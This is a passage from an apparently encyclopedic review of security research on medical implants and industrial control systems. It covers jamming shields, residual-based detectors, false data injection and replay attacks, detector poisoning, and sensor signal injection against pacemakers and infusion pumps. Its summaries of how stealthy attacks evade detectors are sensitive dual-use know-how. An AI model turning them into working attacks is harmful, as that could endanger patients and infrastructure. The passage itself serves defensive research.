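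Manufacturers stressed that the demonstrations were artificial. According to eWeek, Medtronic's chief executive told shareholders that hacking had occurred only in "controlled settings". *Medical Devices* (2012), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report for members of Congress, agreed that the ICD and pump demonstrations had involved no patients and that the FDA knew of no real incident. But it also found that the FDA relied on reports from manufacturers and others who were used to looking for clinical problems and might not recognize a security problem. The absence of reported attacks is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be if someone had been looking for them. When the FDA reviewed the two devices in 2001 and 2006, it considered accidental interference but not deliberate attacks, which it had not regarded as realistic until shortly before the GAO report.

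### The emergency access dilemma

Making an implant reject commands from anyone without a secret key would help protect it from attackers, but could also lock out doctors in an emergency. A patient may arrive unconscious at a hospital that has never treated them and does not have the key, and the staff may need to adjust the implant or switch it off at once. Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues (2011), in *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats*, warn that being unable to do this could be fatal.

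If every hospital, clinic and ambulance held the key, emergency doctors could get access to the implant, but a thief would have many places to steal the key from. A stolen key would also be hard to replace, because an implant has no permanent connection through which the old one could be revoked. Halperin and colleagues gave the example of an ambulance reaching a patient in a remote place, and left key management as an open problem. No attack on a patient was known, so access controls that kept out even a few emergency doctors might have done more harm than good.

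Several proposals therefore relied on physical access to the patient, which a doctor at the bedside has and a distant attacker lacks. Schechter suggested tattooing the key onto the patient in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) proposed a "cloaker", a separate device that shares secret keys with the implant. The implant checks whether its cloaker is present, and emergency staff can gain access by removing it. These designs do not protect against anyone who can touch the patient, but such a person could already do harm by simpler means.

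### Defenses that use no battery power

Replacing an implant's battery requires surgery, and if checking a sender's identity uses battery power, an adversary could drain the battery by sending repeated requests. Halperin and colleagues avoided this with three "zero-power" defenses, which harvest energy from the radio waves of whoever is trying to communicate. They built prototypes on a battery-free computer the size of a postage stamp but did not install any in a real implant.

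Their notification device buzzes when it receives a series of radio requests. To imitate a patient's chest, the researchers placed it under one centimeter of bacon, with ground beef beneath. They measured 84 decibels at the surface and could easily hear it from a meter away. In open air, it reached 67 decibels at one meter, somewhat louder than normal conversation. They also suggested vibration for noisy places and for patients with poor hearing. The buzzer does not block access to the implant, so it neither obstructs an emergency doctor nor stops an attacker, and it depends on the patient being awake and able to move away. The researchers suggested that a later version of the implant could accept communication only after the buzzer had sounded for some time.

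Zero-power authentication does refuse strangers. Every legitimate programmer stores a master key M, and each implant has an identity I and its own key K, which anyone who holds M can calculate:

K = f(M, I)

Here f is a function whose output looks random to anyone without M. When a programmer requests access, the implant sends I and a fresh random number N. The programmer calculates K and returns

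R = E(K, N)

where E is an encryption function. The implant makes the same calculation and grants access only if the answers match. An eavesdropper who records R gains nothing, because the next session uses a different N. Had the ICD used such a check for commands, the replay attacks in the same paper would have failed.

The prototype reliably performed the encryption and comparison on harvested energy alone, but it used a fixed N that the programmer knew in advance, so the test did not cover the full exchange. The design also depends on M staying secret in every programmer. The researchers acknowledged that it has no way to revoke access after a leak, although even then it would be no less secure than the open access of existing ICDs. The design does not help an emergency doctor who has no authorized programmer.

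In their third defense, the implant generates a random key and sends it through the patient's body as sound and vibration, which a microphone pressed to the skin picks up. The implant and the device reading the key can then encrypt their radio traffic. Sending the 128-bit key took 0.4 seconds. The sound measured 75 decibels through a human hand but was too quiet for the researchers' meter to measure when the microphone was not touching the skin.

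This suits an emergency better than a master key, because a doctor with a suitable reader needs only to touch the patient's chest, and a conscious patient can feel the exchange. The exchange may be less secret than it seemed, because the meter could not register sounds below 60 decibels and a more sensitive microphone might have picked up the key from farther away. The researchers noted that the electronics producing the sound might also leak the key as radio waves, and they called for more work on eavesdropping.

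### Guarding the implant from outside

None of these defenses could help people who already had an implant. According to Gollakota and colleagues, Americans received about 300,000 wireless implants a year, each lasting up to ten years. They also argued that adding security software to an implant increases the risk of a bug that leads to a recall. They therefore put the protection in a separate radio called the shield, which a patient could wear as a necklace or brooch.

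The shield blocks direct communication with the implant by jamming it, and authorized programmers communicate through the shield over an encrypted link. To do this, it has to hear the implant while drowning it out for everyone else. If s is the implant's signal and j is random noise that the shield transmits, then, ignoring how signals weaken with distance, an eavesdropper receives

s + j

The shield generated the random noise j, so it can feed an opposite signal into its own receiving antenna and recover s. The noise works like a secret key that the shield never has to share. The shield also listens for commands addressed to the implant and jams any it did not relay. The jammed command fails the implant's error check, so the implant ignores it.

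The researchers tested a prototype with two Medtronic heart implants, again placed in bacon and ground beef. Eavesdroppers got nearly half of the bits wrong at every position tested, no better than guessing. The shield lost only about 0.2% of the implant's messages. With the shield off, an unmodified commercial programmer bought through an auction website could change the therapy settings from as far as 14 meters away. With the shield on, the programmer failed in all 100 attempts at each position, even at 20 centimeters.

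The 14-meter range was far longer than the several centimeters covered by the attacks on the older ICD three years earlier. Gollakota and colleagues attribute the difference to newer radios that manufacturers had introduced for home monitoring and for use during surgery.

Without the shield, a transmitter with 100 times the shield's power could change settings from up to 27 meters away. With the shield on, it succeeded only within five meters and in direct line of sight, and the shield raised an alarm every time. The alarm also sounded for some strong transmissions that failed to change settings, which the researchers considered acceptable.

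In an emergency, a doctor can remove the shield or switch it off. Secure Medicine (2011), a blog by researchers in the field, describes this by saying that the shield "fails open". The implant is therefore also unprotected whenever the patient forgets to wear the shield or the shield's battery runs out. The researchers who tested the shield assumed that an attacker would not try to remove it. Jamming also raises legal questions, and they advised anyone considering the technology to consult a lawyer. In their tests, the shield jammed none of the simulated weather-instrument signals that shared its radio band.

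Li's group also proposed two defenses for insulin pumps and supported both with a security analysis. One uses changing codes, as car keys do, so that a recorded message stops working after use. The other sends signals across the wearer's skin instead of through the air. The group then built MedMon, a separate monitor that can warn the wearer of suspicious messages or jam them. Purdue University's *New firewall to safeguard against medical-device hacking* describes it as a proof of concept that still needed to be smaller.

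MedMon checks both a signal's physical characteristics, such as its strength and direction, and the information in the message. It could therefore in principle flag an implausible glucose value or dose even when the signal looked normal. Zhang and colleagues report that it detected "virtually all naive attacks" and jammed malicious signals before they reached the pump. They report no test against an adversary who knew the monitor's limits for normal messages and kept the false messages within them.

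## 2009 to 2016: detecting false readings with a model of the process

A false reading can look ordinary but be impossible given what the process was doing a moment earlier. If a valve has been filling a tank for ten minutes, the water level should have risen. Engineers had long used this reasoning to find broken sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, point out that older methods, like the proofs for adaptive controllers, rely on limits or statistics that an adversary need not respect. From 2009 onward, researchers studied how well such checks work against an attacker who knows about them.

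### Predict, subtract, test

A model-based detector predicts the next reading, subtracts the prediction from the reading that arrives, and tests the difference, called the residual. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, give a simple example with a water tank:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (inflow − outflow) / area

Here h is the water level, the flows are volumes per second, and the model makes one prediction each second. When engineers have no such equation, they can fit a model to past data.

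The sensors often measure only part of the process's state. A common solution is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the whole state. At each step, the filter uses the model to move the estimate forward, then corrects it by a gain times the residual. The larger the gain, the further the estimate moves from the model's prediction toward the reading. False readings can therefore affect later predictions as well as the current residual.

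The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual r is larger than a threshold T. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but produces more false alarms from ordinary noise. The test checks each residual separately, so an error that keeps r just below T can continue undetected forever.

The cumulative sum test adds up the evidence. It starts with S = 0 and updates S after each reading:

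S ← the larger of 0 and S + |r| − b

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ, and the test then resets S to zero. The constant b allows for normal error, and designers set it a little above the average size of the residual in normal operation so that S usually falls back toward zero. If b is too small, ordinary noise causes false alarms, and if it is too large, the test misses lasting errors smaller than b. Raising τ makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

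Suppose T is 5, b is 2 and τ is 10. A residual that stays at 4 never triggers the one-step test, but it raises S by 2 with each reading and triggers the cumulative sum test at the sixth. A single residual of 11 triggers the one-step test, while S reaches only 9 and then declines. A steady residual of 1.5 triggers neither test.

The cumulative sum also gives a guarantee. If n readings pass without an alarm, their residuals cannot add up to more than

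n b + τ

because S grows by at least |r| − b each time and never exceeds τ. Over a long period the average undetected residual is therefore at most slightly above b. With the one-step test it can be as large as T. The guarantee covers only the residual, however, and the error in the process itself can be much larger.

### Errors that fit the model

The control center of an electric grid collects readings from many meters and calculates the state of the network that fits them best. In a simplified linear model,

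z = H x + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the state, e is the meters' errors, and H is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and electrical properties. There are more readings than state variables, so the readings can be checked against one another. The center estimates x, calculates what the meters should have shown, and raises an alarm if the overall residual is too large. When meter errors follow a normal distribution, engineers can calculate the threshold that gives any chosen probability of a false alarm.

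Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some errors leave the residual unchanged. The residual measures how badly the readings disagree with one another under the model. If the false readings together match a different possible state of the grid, the estimate moves to that state. The readings calculated from the estimate then shift by the same amounts as the measured readings, so the difference between them stays the same.

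For example, if one line brings power into a junction and two take it out, readings of 100 in, 60 out and 40 out are consistent. Changing only the first to 110 breaks the balance, but changing all three to 110, 65 and 45 preserves it. Lowering the alarm threshold would not detect the second change, because the false readings fit as well as the true ones.

The theorem disproved an assumption behind the existing methods for handling bad grid data. Some could deal with several related errors at once, but according to Liu and colleagues, all the methods relied on the same residual test to detect errors.

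The adversary needs to know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to find out, and has to alter several meters consistently. In simulations of the largest standard network tested, which had 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, compromising 10 meters was enough in most cases to introduce a chosen error into one chosen state variable. The researchers studied only the linear model, which is less accurate than the full equations for alternating current.

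That grid model treats each set of readings separately. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) models a process that changes over time, monitored by a Kalman filter and a failure detector. An attacker can destabilize this system without being detected only if the process has an unstable mode, meaning a pattern of movement that grows if nothing corrects it, and the compromised sensors satisfy a technical condition.

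### Recorded readings and Stuxnet

An adversary who replays old sensor readings may not need a model of the process, because those readings are consistent with its physics. The best-known case is Stuxnet, which became public in 2010. It sabotaged centrifuges by changing their rotation speed while operators saw recorded normal values. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014) say in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* that Stuxnet drew researchers' attention to replay attacks. Mo and Sinopoli had already analyzed these attacks in 2009.

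Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, summarize that analysis. Consider two runs of the same filter and controller, one during the recording and one during the replay. Both receive the same readings but start from different estimates. At each step, the difference between their estimates is multiplied by

(A + B L)(I − K C)

where A describes how the process moves by itself, B how commands affect it and C how sensors measure it. L is the controller's gain, K is the filter's gain, and I leaves a value unchanged. If repeated multiplication makes the difference shrink to nothing, the replay soon produces the same residuals as the original recording, and the detector raises alarms no more often than in normal operation. If the difference grows instead, detection becomes certain.

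Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, later called a physical watermark, to the control commands of systems in the vulnerable group. The detector has a record of the signal and checks whether the readings respond to it. Replayed readings reflect an old random signal, which does not match the current one.

The watermark makes control worse, because the commands are no longer the best ones for the process. Mo and Sinopoli showed that this loss of performance and the rise in the detector's average test value during a replay are both proportional to the watermark's variance, a measure of its strength. To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a quantity changes at each step by the command plus a random disturbance, and the sensor's error has the same variance as the disturbance. Performance is measured by the average squared deviation from the target plus the average squared command,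 and a lower sum is better.

| Watermark variance, as a share of the disturbance's | Increase in control cost | Increase in average test value during a replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 59% | 39% |
| 100% | 117% | 78% |

An 8% increase is hard to notice in one noisy reading. The detector can add up its results over a longer period, but this delays the alarm. Designers can choose the watermark that gives the best detection for a fixed loss of performance. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) supported this approach with simulations in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*. In an insulin pump, a watermark would randomly change the dose, so even a small watermark would need a medical justification.

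The early designs also require an accurate model. Liu, Mo and Johansson later described a method that estimates the model while the system runs and adjusts the watermark accordingly. In a simulation with a cost limit of 10%, the method learned for 10,000 steps and then produced a clear signal when the adversary replayed 100 recorded readings. Its proof assumes that no attack takes place during the learning phase.

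Other researchers extended the method or found gaps in it. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) developed tests for several broader classes of system. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro) reexamined the original scheme. According to Liu, Mo and Johansson, Rubio-Hernán's work showed that the scheme misses some adversaries who do more than replay data, and proposed using several watermarks. Evidence from physical equipment came later, including tests on a water distribution testbed in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, 2022).

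### Recovering the true state

An alarm can alert operators to a problem without showing them the true state of the process. In work published in final form in 2014, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi studied when a controller can recover that state despite false readings. In their model, the adversary can choose false values of any size and pattern but controls only a limited number of sensors, which stay the same throughout.

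They proved that recovery is impossible if half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Suppose four thermometers measure the same tank, two showing 20 degrees and two showing 25. Either pair could be false, and there is no way to calculate which. With five thermometers, only two of them false, the true value is the one that at least three of them show.

Real sensors usually measure different things, so the general condition depends on how the whole process evolves. A system can withstand q corrupted sensors only if, for any two different starting states, the true readings of more than 2q sensors would differ at some point. Otherwise an adversary controlling q sensors in one case and q others in the second could make the two histories look identical. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems reach the best possible limit, which for p sensors is the largest whole number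 below p/2. Tolerating even one corrupted sensor therefore requires at least three sensors, so this method does not protect an insulin system with a single glucose sensor.

The ideal recovery method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain the readings, but this search quickly becomes impractical as systems grow. The researchers replaced it with a faster method that minimizes the total size of the unexplained errors. The faster method can fail where the ideal one would succeed.

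They tested the method on a simulated grid with 14 connection points, 10 state variables and 35 sensors, running 200 trials for each number of corrupted sensors. It recovered the state in every trial with up to four corrupted sensors, and in more than 90% of trials with up to 12. They chose the corrupted sensors at random but never corrupted the one that measured the angle of a generator's rotor. The other sensors cannot determine the full state without it. By the paper's condition, recovery on this grid is therefore not guaranteed with even one corrupted sensor, unless the operator can protect the rotor sensor.

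The theory also assumes an exact linear model and sensors without ordinary noise. Under those assumptions, a better controller cannot overcome the limit. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if some controller can bring the process to its target quickly enough despite q corrupted sensors, the readings contain enough information to recover the state. Designers therefore lose nothing by building a resilient estimator first and connecting it to an ordinary controller.

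### Measuring what a detector lets through

Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier detectors and found that most used the one-step test and that there was no common way to compare the detectors. Their first experiments showed how misleading a high detection rate can be.

The researchers worked on a room-sized water treatment plant, where a controller adds acid to keep the water's pH close to 7. A pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. When they sent falsely high pH readings, the pump kept adding acid, and both the one-step test and the cumulative sum raised an alarm. When they made the pump keep running despite commands to stop, only the cumulative sum raised an alarm. It also detected several random attacks, which would have given it a detection rate of 100%.

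None of these attacks adapted to the detector. Urbina and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure, which assumes that the adversary knows the model, the test and the thresholds and never triggers an alarm. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they judged a detector by how far the adversary can push the process in a given time, compared with how often the detector raises false alarms.

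They measured false alarms by the average time between them, because a percentage can be hard to interpret. If 0.1% of readings cause a false alarm, a detector that checks every second will produce one about every 17 minutes, while a detector that checks every five minutes will produce one about every three and a half days.

By this measure, the pH detector looked much weaker. With a linear model, an adversary could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without being detected. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely.

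The tank experiment compared the two tests using the same accurate model. The controller closed the inlet at 0.8 meters and the tank overflowed at 1.1 meters, so an overflow required the true level to be 0.3 meters above the reported one. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks lasting 40 minutes on average. With the one-step test, the adversary could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. The cumulative sum test prevented a spill at a threshold that caused a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That figure comes from only eight hours of normal operation, or roughly three false alarms.

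Urbina and colleagues also analyzed more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic from a working US water facility with over 100 controllers. They calculated how far false readings could depart from the recorded ones without raising an alarm, but did not attack the facility itself. The cumulative sum again allowed less deviation. Models that combined closely related signals did better than models of single signals if the attacker controlled only one of the related signals.

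In simulations of a power grid, a controller with an integral term, which is a running sum of errors, eventually corrected the effects of a compromised actuator and returned the frequency to 60 hertz. The integral term did not reduce the lasting harm from false sensor readings, because the controller was correcting the false value. The temporary deviation from an actuator attack could still matter, since a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can permanently damage generators.

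An adversary who controls every sensor and actuator can still avoid an alarm. Even when an alarm does sound, responding to it is still a problem. Cárdenas, one of Urbina's coauthors, had earlier worked with other colleagues on a controller that replaces sensor readings with the model's predictions after an alarm. A false alarm would trigger the same switch, so they checked that switching would not itself make the process unsafe.

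### Detectors that retrain

A fixed model becomes less accurate as equipment ages or conditions change. Retraining the detector on recent data solves this, but it also makes the detector an adaptive system with its own form of parameter drift, because false data can change which readings it classifies as normal.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an adversary can shift the center of a simple detector used in computer security. The detector represents each piece of data as a point and uses the average of past points as its center. If a new point lies within a radius r of the center, the detector accepts it and recalculates the center. Otherwise, it raises an alarm. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the adversary knows the detector and its data and can add points but cannot change existing ones.

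The result depends on how long the detector remembers. Suppose it starts with n points and keeps everything. A new point can move the center by at most r divided by the number of points stored, and that number keeps growing. After i false points, the center has moved by no more than

r · ln(1 + i/n)

Because of the logarithm, each further step takes the adversary much more effort. Kloft and Laskov credit Nelson and Joseph with first showing, in 2006, that this effort grows exponentially. But a detector that never discards old data also follows genuine changes more and more slowly.

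If the detector instead gives its average a fixed memory of n points, every false point can move the center by r/n. In the worst case, the total movement is

r · i/n

with no upper limit. Deleting a random point at each update gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that deletes the stored point closest to the new one, which might seem safer because it preserves variety. The movement still grew in a straight line, and with data of many dimensions it was faster than under the simple fixed-memory rule. A larger memory slows the adversary but also slows legitimate adaptation.

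The outlook is much better when the adversary supplies only a fraction ν of the data. False points push the center away, while honest points pull it back more strongly the farther it has moved. On average the push is proportional to ν r and the pull to (1 − ν) times the distance moved. They balance at a distance of

r · ν / (1 − ν)

If 5% of the data are false, the center moves by about 0.053 r on average, however long the attack continues. Half of the data would have to be false to move it by a full radius. The table uses a memory or starting set of 1,000 points.

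| How the detector learns | False points needed to move the center by r | False points needed to move it by 3r |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data | At least 1,719 | At least 19,086 |
| Fixed memory, all new data false | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fixed memory, 5% of new data false | Average movement stays below 0.053 r | Average movement stays below 0.053 r |

This calculation assumes that the detector continues to accept every honest point. In practice, a shifted center may cause it to reject some of them, weakening the pull back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard that monitors the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a saved safe state and temporarily stops learning. The average movement then stays below

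r · (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 5% false data and a false alarm limit of 1%, this is about 0.063 r. The safeguard needs a trustworthy saved state and a way to tell which alarms are false.

The researchers also tested a detector on real web traffic, using 2,950 normal requests and examples from 20 classes of attack. They trained it on 250 normal requests and gave the adversary full control of the new data. To make the detector accept an attack, the adversary had to replace at most 35% of the original training points. Some attacks needed no replacements because the detector already accepted them.

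The cap on movement suits a web server, where one adversary's requests mix with those of many honest visitors. It assumes that false points arrive at random among honest ones and that the honest data still average to the original center. An adversary who controls a device's only sensor supplies all of its data during the attack, so ν is 1 and there is no cap. The detector's memory then limits only how quickly the center can move.

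## 2013 to 2020: false signals aimed at the sensor itself

A sensor converts a physical quantity into a small voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, and a converter turns it into a number. Encryption can begin only after this conversion. If an adversary falsifies the voltage before then, the device encrypts a false number, the receiver correctly confirms which sensor sent it, and nothing looks wrong. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write that cryptography has mostly solved the problem of secure communication between digital components, but that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself.

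In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) model the altered signal as the genuine signal plus what the adversary adds, as Teixeira and colleagues did for false data. If the added signal is much larger than the genuine one, the output mostly follows the added signal. A cryptographic check can reveal that a number was changed in transit, but a voltage has no such check.

Sensor circuits are also easier to disturb than digital ones. A processor running on two volts reads anything above one volt as a 1, so a disturbance of a few thousandths of a volt changes nothing. The heart's electrical signal is only a few thousandths of a volt, so the same disturbance can mask it.

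Engineers had long known that stray interference can disrupt heart implants. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, Foo Kune and colleagues were the first to treat this as a security problem. Foo Kune's team also showed a medical controller acting on a false reading, which none of the attacks of 2008 to 2012 had done.

### Heart implants in air and in salt water

Most pacemakers pace only when they don't sense a natural heartbeat, so a false beat can stop the pacing. A false signal of ventricular fibrillation can make an ICD deliver a shock. Foo Kune and colleagues tried to cause both errors with electromagnetic interference in tests on one pacemaker and three ICDs.

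The tests began in open air and then moved to conditions closer to a human body. These included a saltwater bath, made to the industry standard for interference tests on heart devices, and a synthetic body with circulating salt water and a partial heart model. A cardiologist threaded the leads into the model as in a real operation. The table gives the median of the greatest distances at which each device responded.

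| Device | Pacing stopped, open air | Shock, open air | Pacing stopped, device and leads in salt water | Pacing stopped, only lead tips in salt water | Pacing stopped, synthetic body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Adapta (pacemaker) | 1.40 m | Not applicable | No effect | 3 cm | Untested |
| Medtronic InSync Sentry | 1.57 m | 1.67 m | No effect | 5 cm | 8 cm |
| Boston Scientific Cognis 100-D | 1.34 m | No effect | No effect | Untested | Untested |
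| St. Jude Promote | 0.68 m | No effect | No effect | Untested | Untested |

For the one device tested in the synthetic body, the range fell to about a twentieth of its open-air value, but that result comes from only two trials, compared with 20 in open air for most of the devices. The researchers could not trigger a shock in salt water.

These implants measure the voltage difference between two conductors in the lead. In air, interference affected the two conductors slightly differently, which created a false signal. With the tips in salt water, the difference became very small, which explains the drop.

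The paper's abstract gives a range of under 5 cm with the device and leads immersed, but in the detailed results, full immersion prevented any effect on pacing. The 5 cm figure comes from the test with only the lead tips in the water. Foo Kune and colleagues noted that a stronger transmitter could make up for some of the loss, but they saw no urgent risk to public health.

### An infusion pump that miscounted drops

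Hospital infusion pumps push fluid through a tube into a patient's vein. Some models check the flow with a drop sensor, which clamps around a transparent chamber in the tube. A lamp on one side sends infrared light to a receiver on the other. Each falling drop briefly dims the light, and the pump counts these dips.

Park, Son and colleagues (2016), in *This ain't your dose*, shone a second infrared source at the receiver to hide real drops or create false ones. Hiding drops made one of their two pumps run faster, and creating false drops slowed both. Over 10 minutes, the attacks made a pump deliver as much as 3.33 times the intended volume, or as little as 0.65 times.

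Both pumps had safety certification for the European market. Only one overdosed, and only at lower flow settings. In the other, the extra light blinded the sensor without speeding up the motor, so the researchers could only make it deliver too little. They repeated each dosing test five times, with the light source about 10 cm from the sensor. They also spoofed a sensor from 12 meters away, though the beam was hard to aim at that distance.

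Crude interference set off an alarm on the pump that could deliver an overdose, but when the researchers kept the false drop count plausible, the alarm did not sound. Published safety requirements for infusion pumps call for an alarm when a flow sensor reads more than 10% too high for over 15 minutes. Park and colleagues point out that this rule does not account for someone falsifying the sensor's readings.

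Manufacturers add drop sensors to make dosing more accurate and to double-check the flow. Park and colleagues note that motor speed also gives a precise estimate of the flow rate. During an overdose, the motor was pushing far more fluid than the drop count indicated. A residual test comparing the two estimates could have detected the discrepancy from data the pump already had.

### Sound and motion sensors

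The accelerometers in phones measure the movement of a microscopic mass, and sound can shake that mass. Earlier researchers had destabilized drones by using sound to disable their gyroscopes, which measure rotation. In 2017 Trippel, Weisse and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use sound to choose the values an accelerometer reports.

Researchers could control a motion sensor's output with sound for short periods and from up to 10 cm away. In one demonstration, a phone controlled a toy car according to how the user tilted it, and the researchers used sound to steer the car while the phone lay still. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that in 2018 Tu and colleagues kept control for longer and from as far as 7.8 meters. In 2019, Tu and colleagues interfered with temperature sensors from up to six meters away. As of that year, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen knew of no such attack outside a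 laboratory.

### A check that silences the sensor

In 2015, Shoukry and colleagues proposed a defense called PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication). It applies to active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. The drop sensor is an active sensor because it supplies its own infrared light.

At random moments, the sensor briefly turns off its lamp. The receiver should then detect no light. Any light it does detect must come from another source, and the sensor raises an alarm. The pauses are too short to spoil the measurement.

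An adversary who watches the lamp could try to go dark at the same moment. PyCRA relies on the adversary needing some time to notice the pause and react. But the detector is digital, so it samples the light only at separate moments. Let d be the adversary's delay and T the time between samples. A pause is certain to expose the adversary only if

d > T

because then at least one sample falls while the false light is still on. An adversary who reacts faster can stop between two samples and leave no trace in the data. The designer can respond by sampling more often, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite the objection that sampling fast enough to reach the physical limits on an adversary's speed would demand too much computation in practice.

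Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed in *Sampling Race* that this weakness was real. They built PyCRA's check into a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with cheap, simple electronics. They concluded that no robust defense yet existed for active sensors in general.

Four of the five researchers had also worked on the infusion pump study, which appeared the same year and recommended PyCRA for drop sensors. The two papers are compatible. Random pauses should have exposed the pump attack, which did not monitor the sensor's lamp, but they would not stop an adversary who redesigned the attack to follow the lamp.

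In *SoK*, a 2020 attempt to systematize research on attacks and defenses for analog sensors, Yan, Shin (one of the lead authors) and colleagues took a milder view. They wrote that PyCRA would make attacks much harder, though more capable attackers may still overcome it. The 2016 bypass needed little equipment, so "much harder" probably describes the skill required better than the cost.

Even a perfect version of PyCRA could protect only active sensors, such as those that measure distance with reflected light or ultrasound. A pacemaker's electrodes are passive, because they pick up a signal from the heart. The enzyme sensor in a CGM also emits no signal that it could switch off.

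Zhang and Rasmussen later adapted the idea to passive sensors. Their design switches the sensor itself off and on in a secret pattern. Any signal that arrives while the sensor is off must have entered through the wiring, so the design can reveal electromagnetic interference. It would probably not reveal false light or sound acting on the sensor, since that signal would disappear whenever the sensor was off.

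### Which defenses have researchers tested?

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen recorded whether each of 34 papers evaluated a defense or only proposed one. The table counts their entries. Some papers appear in several rows, and most concern microphones, hard drives and other equipment outside medicine.

| Defense | Papers that tested it | Papers that only proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| More shielding | 3 | 15 |
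| Better filtering | 1 | 10 |
| Hardware less sensitive to interference | 3 | 9 |
| Combining several sensors | 2 | 6 |
| Changing how or when the sensor samples | 4 | 2 |
| Detecting unusual readings or surroundings | 8 | 8 |

PyCRA counts as one of the four tested sampling methods, but a defense can be tested without holding up. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen judged that the defenses' effectiveness was still mostly theoretical, and found that papers discussed the costs only superficially.

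Yan and colleagues grouped the defenses by the step of an attack that each one interrupts. An adversary must first get a signal into the circuit and then, in many cases, shape it into a believable reading. Blocking any necessary step stops the attack. The grouping helps designers compare defenses across different sensors, but it does not show how well a particular defense works.

Shielding and filtering are among the defenses with the clearest measurements. Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam with conducting material. Although they left large holes for the lens, buttons and microphone, an adversary would have needed 10,000 times as much power to produce the same false sound. In open space, where signal power falls with the square of the distance, this would cut a transmitter's range to roughly a hundredth. A filter achieved a similar reduction in a test for audio equipment. In heart leads,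 using two conductors instead of one reduced the false signal's power by a factor of about 1,000.

However, the open-air attacks worked even though implants already used filters and two-conductor leads. A filter removes signals outside the range the sensor needs, so it cannot remove a false heartbeat in the same range as a real one without also removing the real one. Shielding has a similar limit because the sensor must remain exposed to whatever it measures. Yan and colleagues give the example of lidar, which measures distance with laser light and therefore cannot block lasers.

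The drop sensor is easier to shield because everything it measures happens inside a small chamber. Park and colleagues suggested enclosing the sensor, which would raise the cost. They also proposed an alarm for any light brighter than the sensor's own lamp can produce, which should detect attempts to blind the receiver. They did not test either remedy.

Another approach, called sensor fusion, is to compare different kinds of sensor, on the assumption that an adversary will find it harder to fool them all at once. Yan and colleagues describe it as "commonly suggested", but only two of the 34 papers tested it. In one of those two, Nashimoto and colleagues considered an adversary who used both sound and electromagnetic interference, so adding a second type of sensor does not guarantee independent readings.

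A system with two sensors can raise an alarm when their readings differ, but under the limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved, it cannot determine which reading is correct. Extra sensors also add cost, and in an implant they would need space and power.

Unlike shielding and filtering, fusion can help when someone manipulates what a sensor measures rather than the sensor itself. If someone warms a thermometer with a hair dryer, it correctly measures air that is hotter than the rest of the room. A second thermometer elsewhere in the room could reveal the problem. Yan and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis because the sensor has worked properly.

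### Asking the heart

A device that acts on the body can sometimes use the body's response to check its sensor. Foo Kune and colleagues designed such a test for pacemakers. During the absolute refractory period, a short interval just after heart muscle contracts, a small pacing pulse cannot make the muscle contract again. The implant therefore sends a pulse as soon as it senses a beat. If the beat was real, the muscle should not respond. A response means that the sensed beat was false or that interference has produced another false peak, and in either case the implant should stop relying on the signal.

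A false beat can pass the test by chance if it arrives while the muscle is still recovering from a real one. For an adversary who cannot see the heart's rhythm, the probability is

P = length of the refractory period / time between beats

With a period of 200 milliseconds and one beat per second, P is 20%. If the implant repeats the test n times and the results are independent, the adversary passes every test with probability Pⁿ, or 0.8% for three tests. But a steady series of false beats does not produce independent results, so Foo Kune and colleagues give Pⁿ as the minimum chance of escaping detection, and the true chance may be much higher.

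They tested the method only in a computer model of the heart, not on tissue or in an implant. The simulated muscle ignored a pulse sent during the refractory period and responded to one sent afterward, as expected. They called for more study of the method's medical effects. Like Mo and Sinopoli's watermark, the method checks the sensor by disturbing the process, in this case a patient's heartbeat.

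A gentler option is to measure the interference. An implant can use its communication antenna to compare the current level with the level in a quiet place. In the open-air tests, pacing stopped once the interference reached 2.1 times the quiet level. The implant could then estimate the false signal and subtract it. In a test on a simulated heartbeat, the estimate was poor at first but improved quickly.

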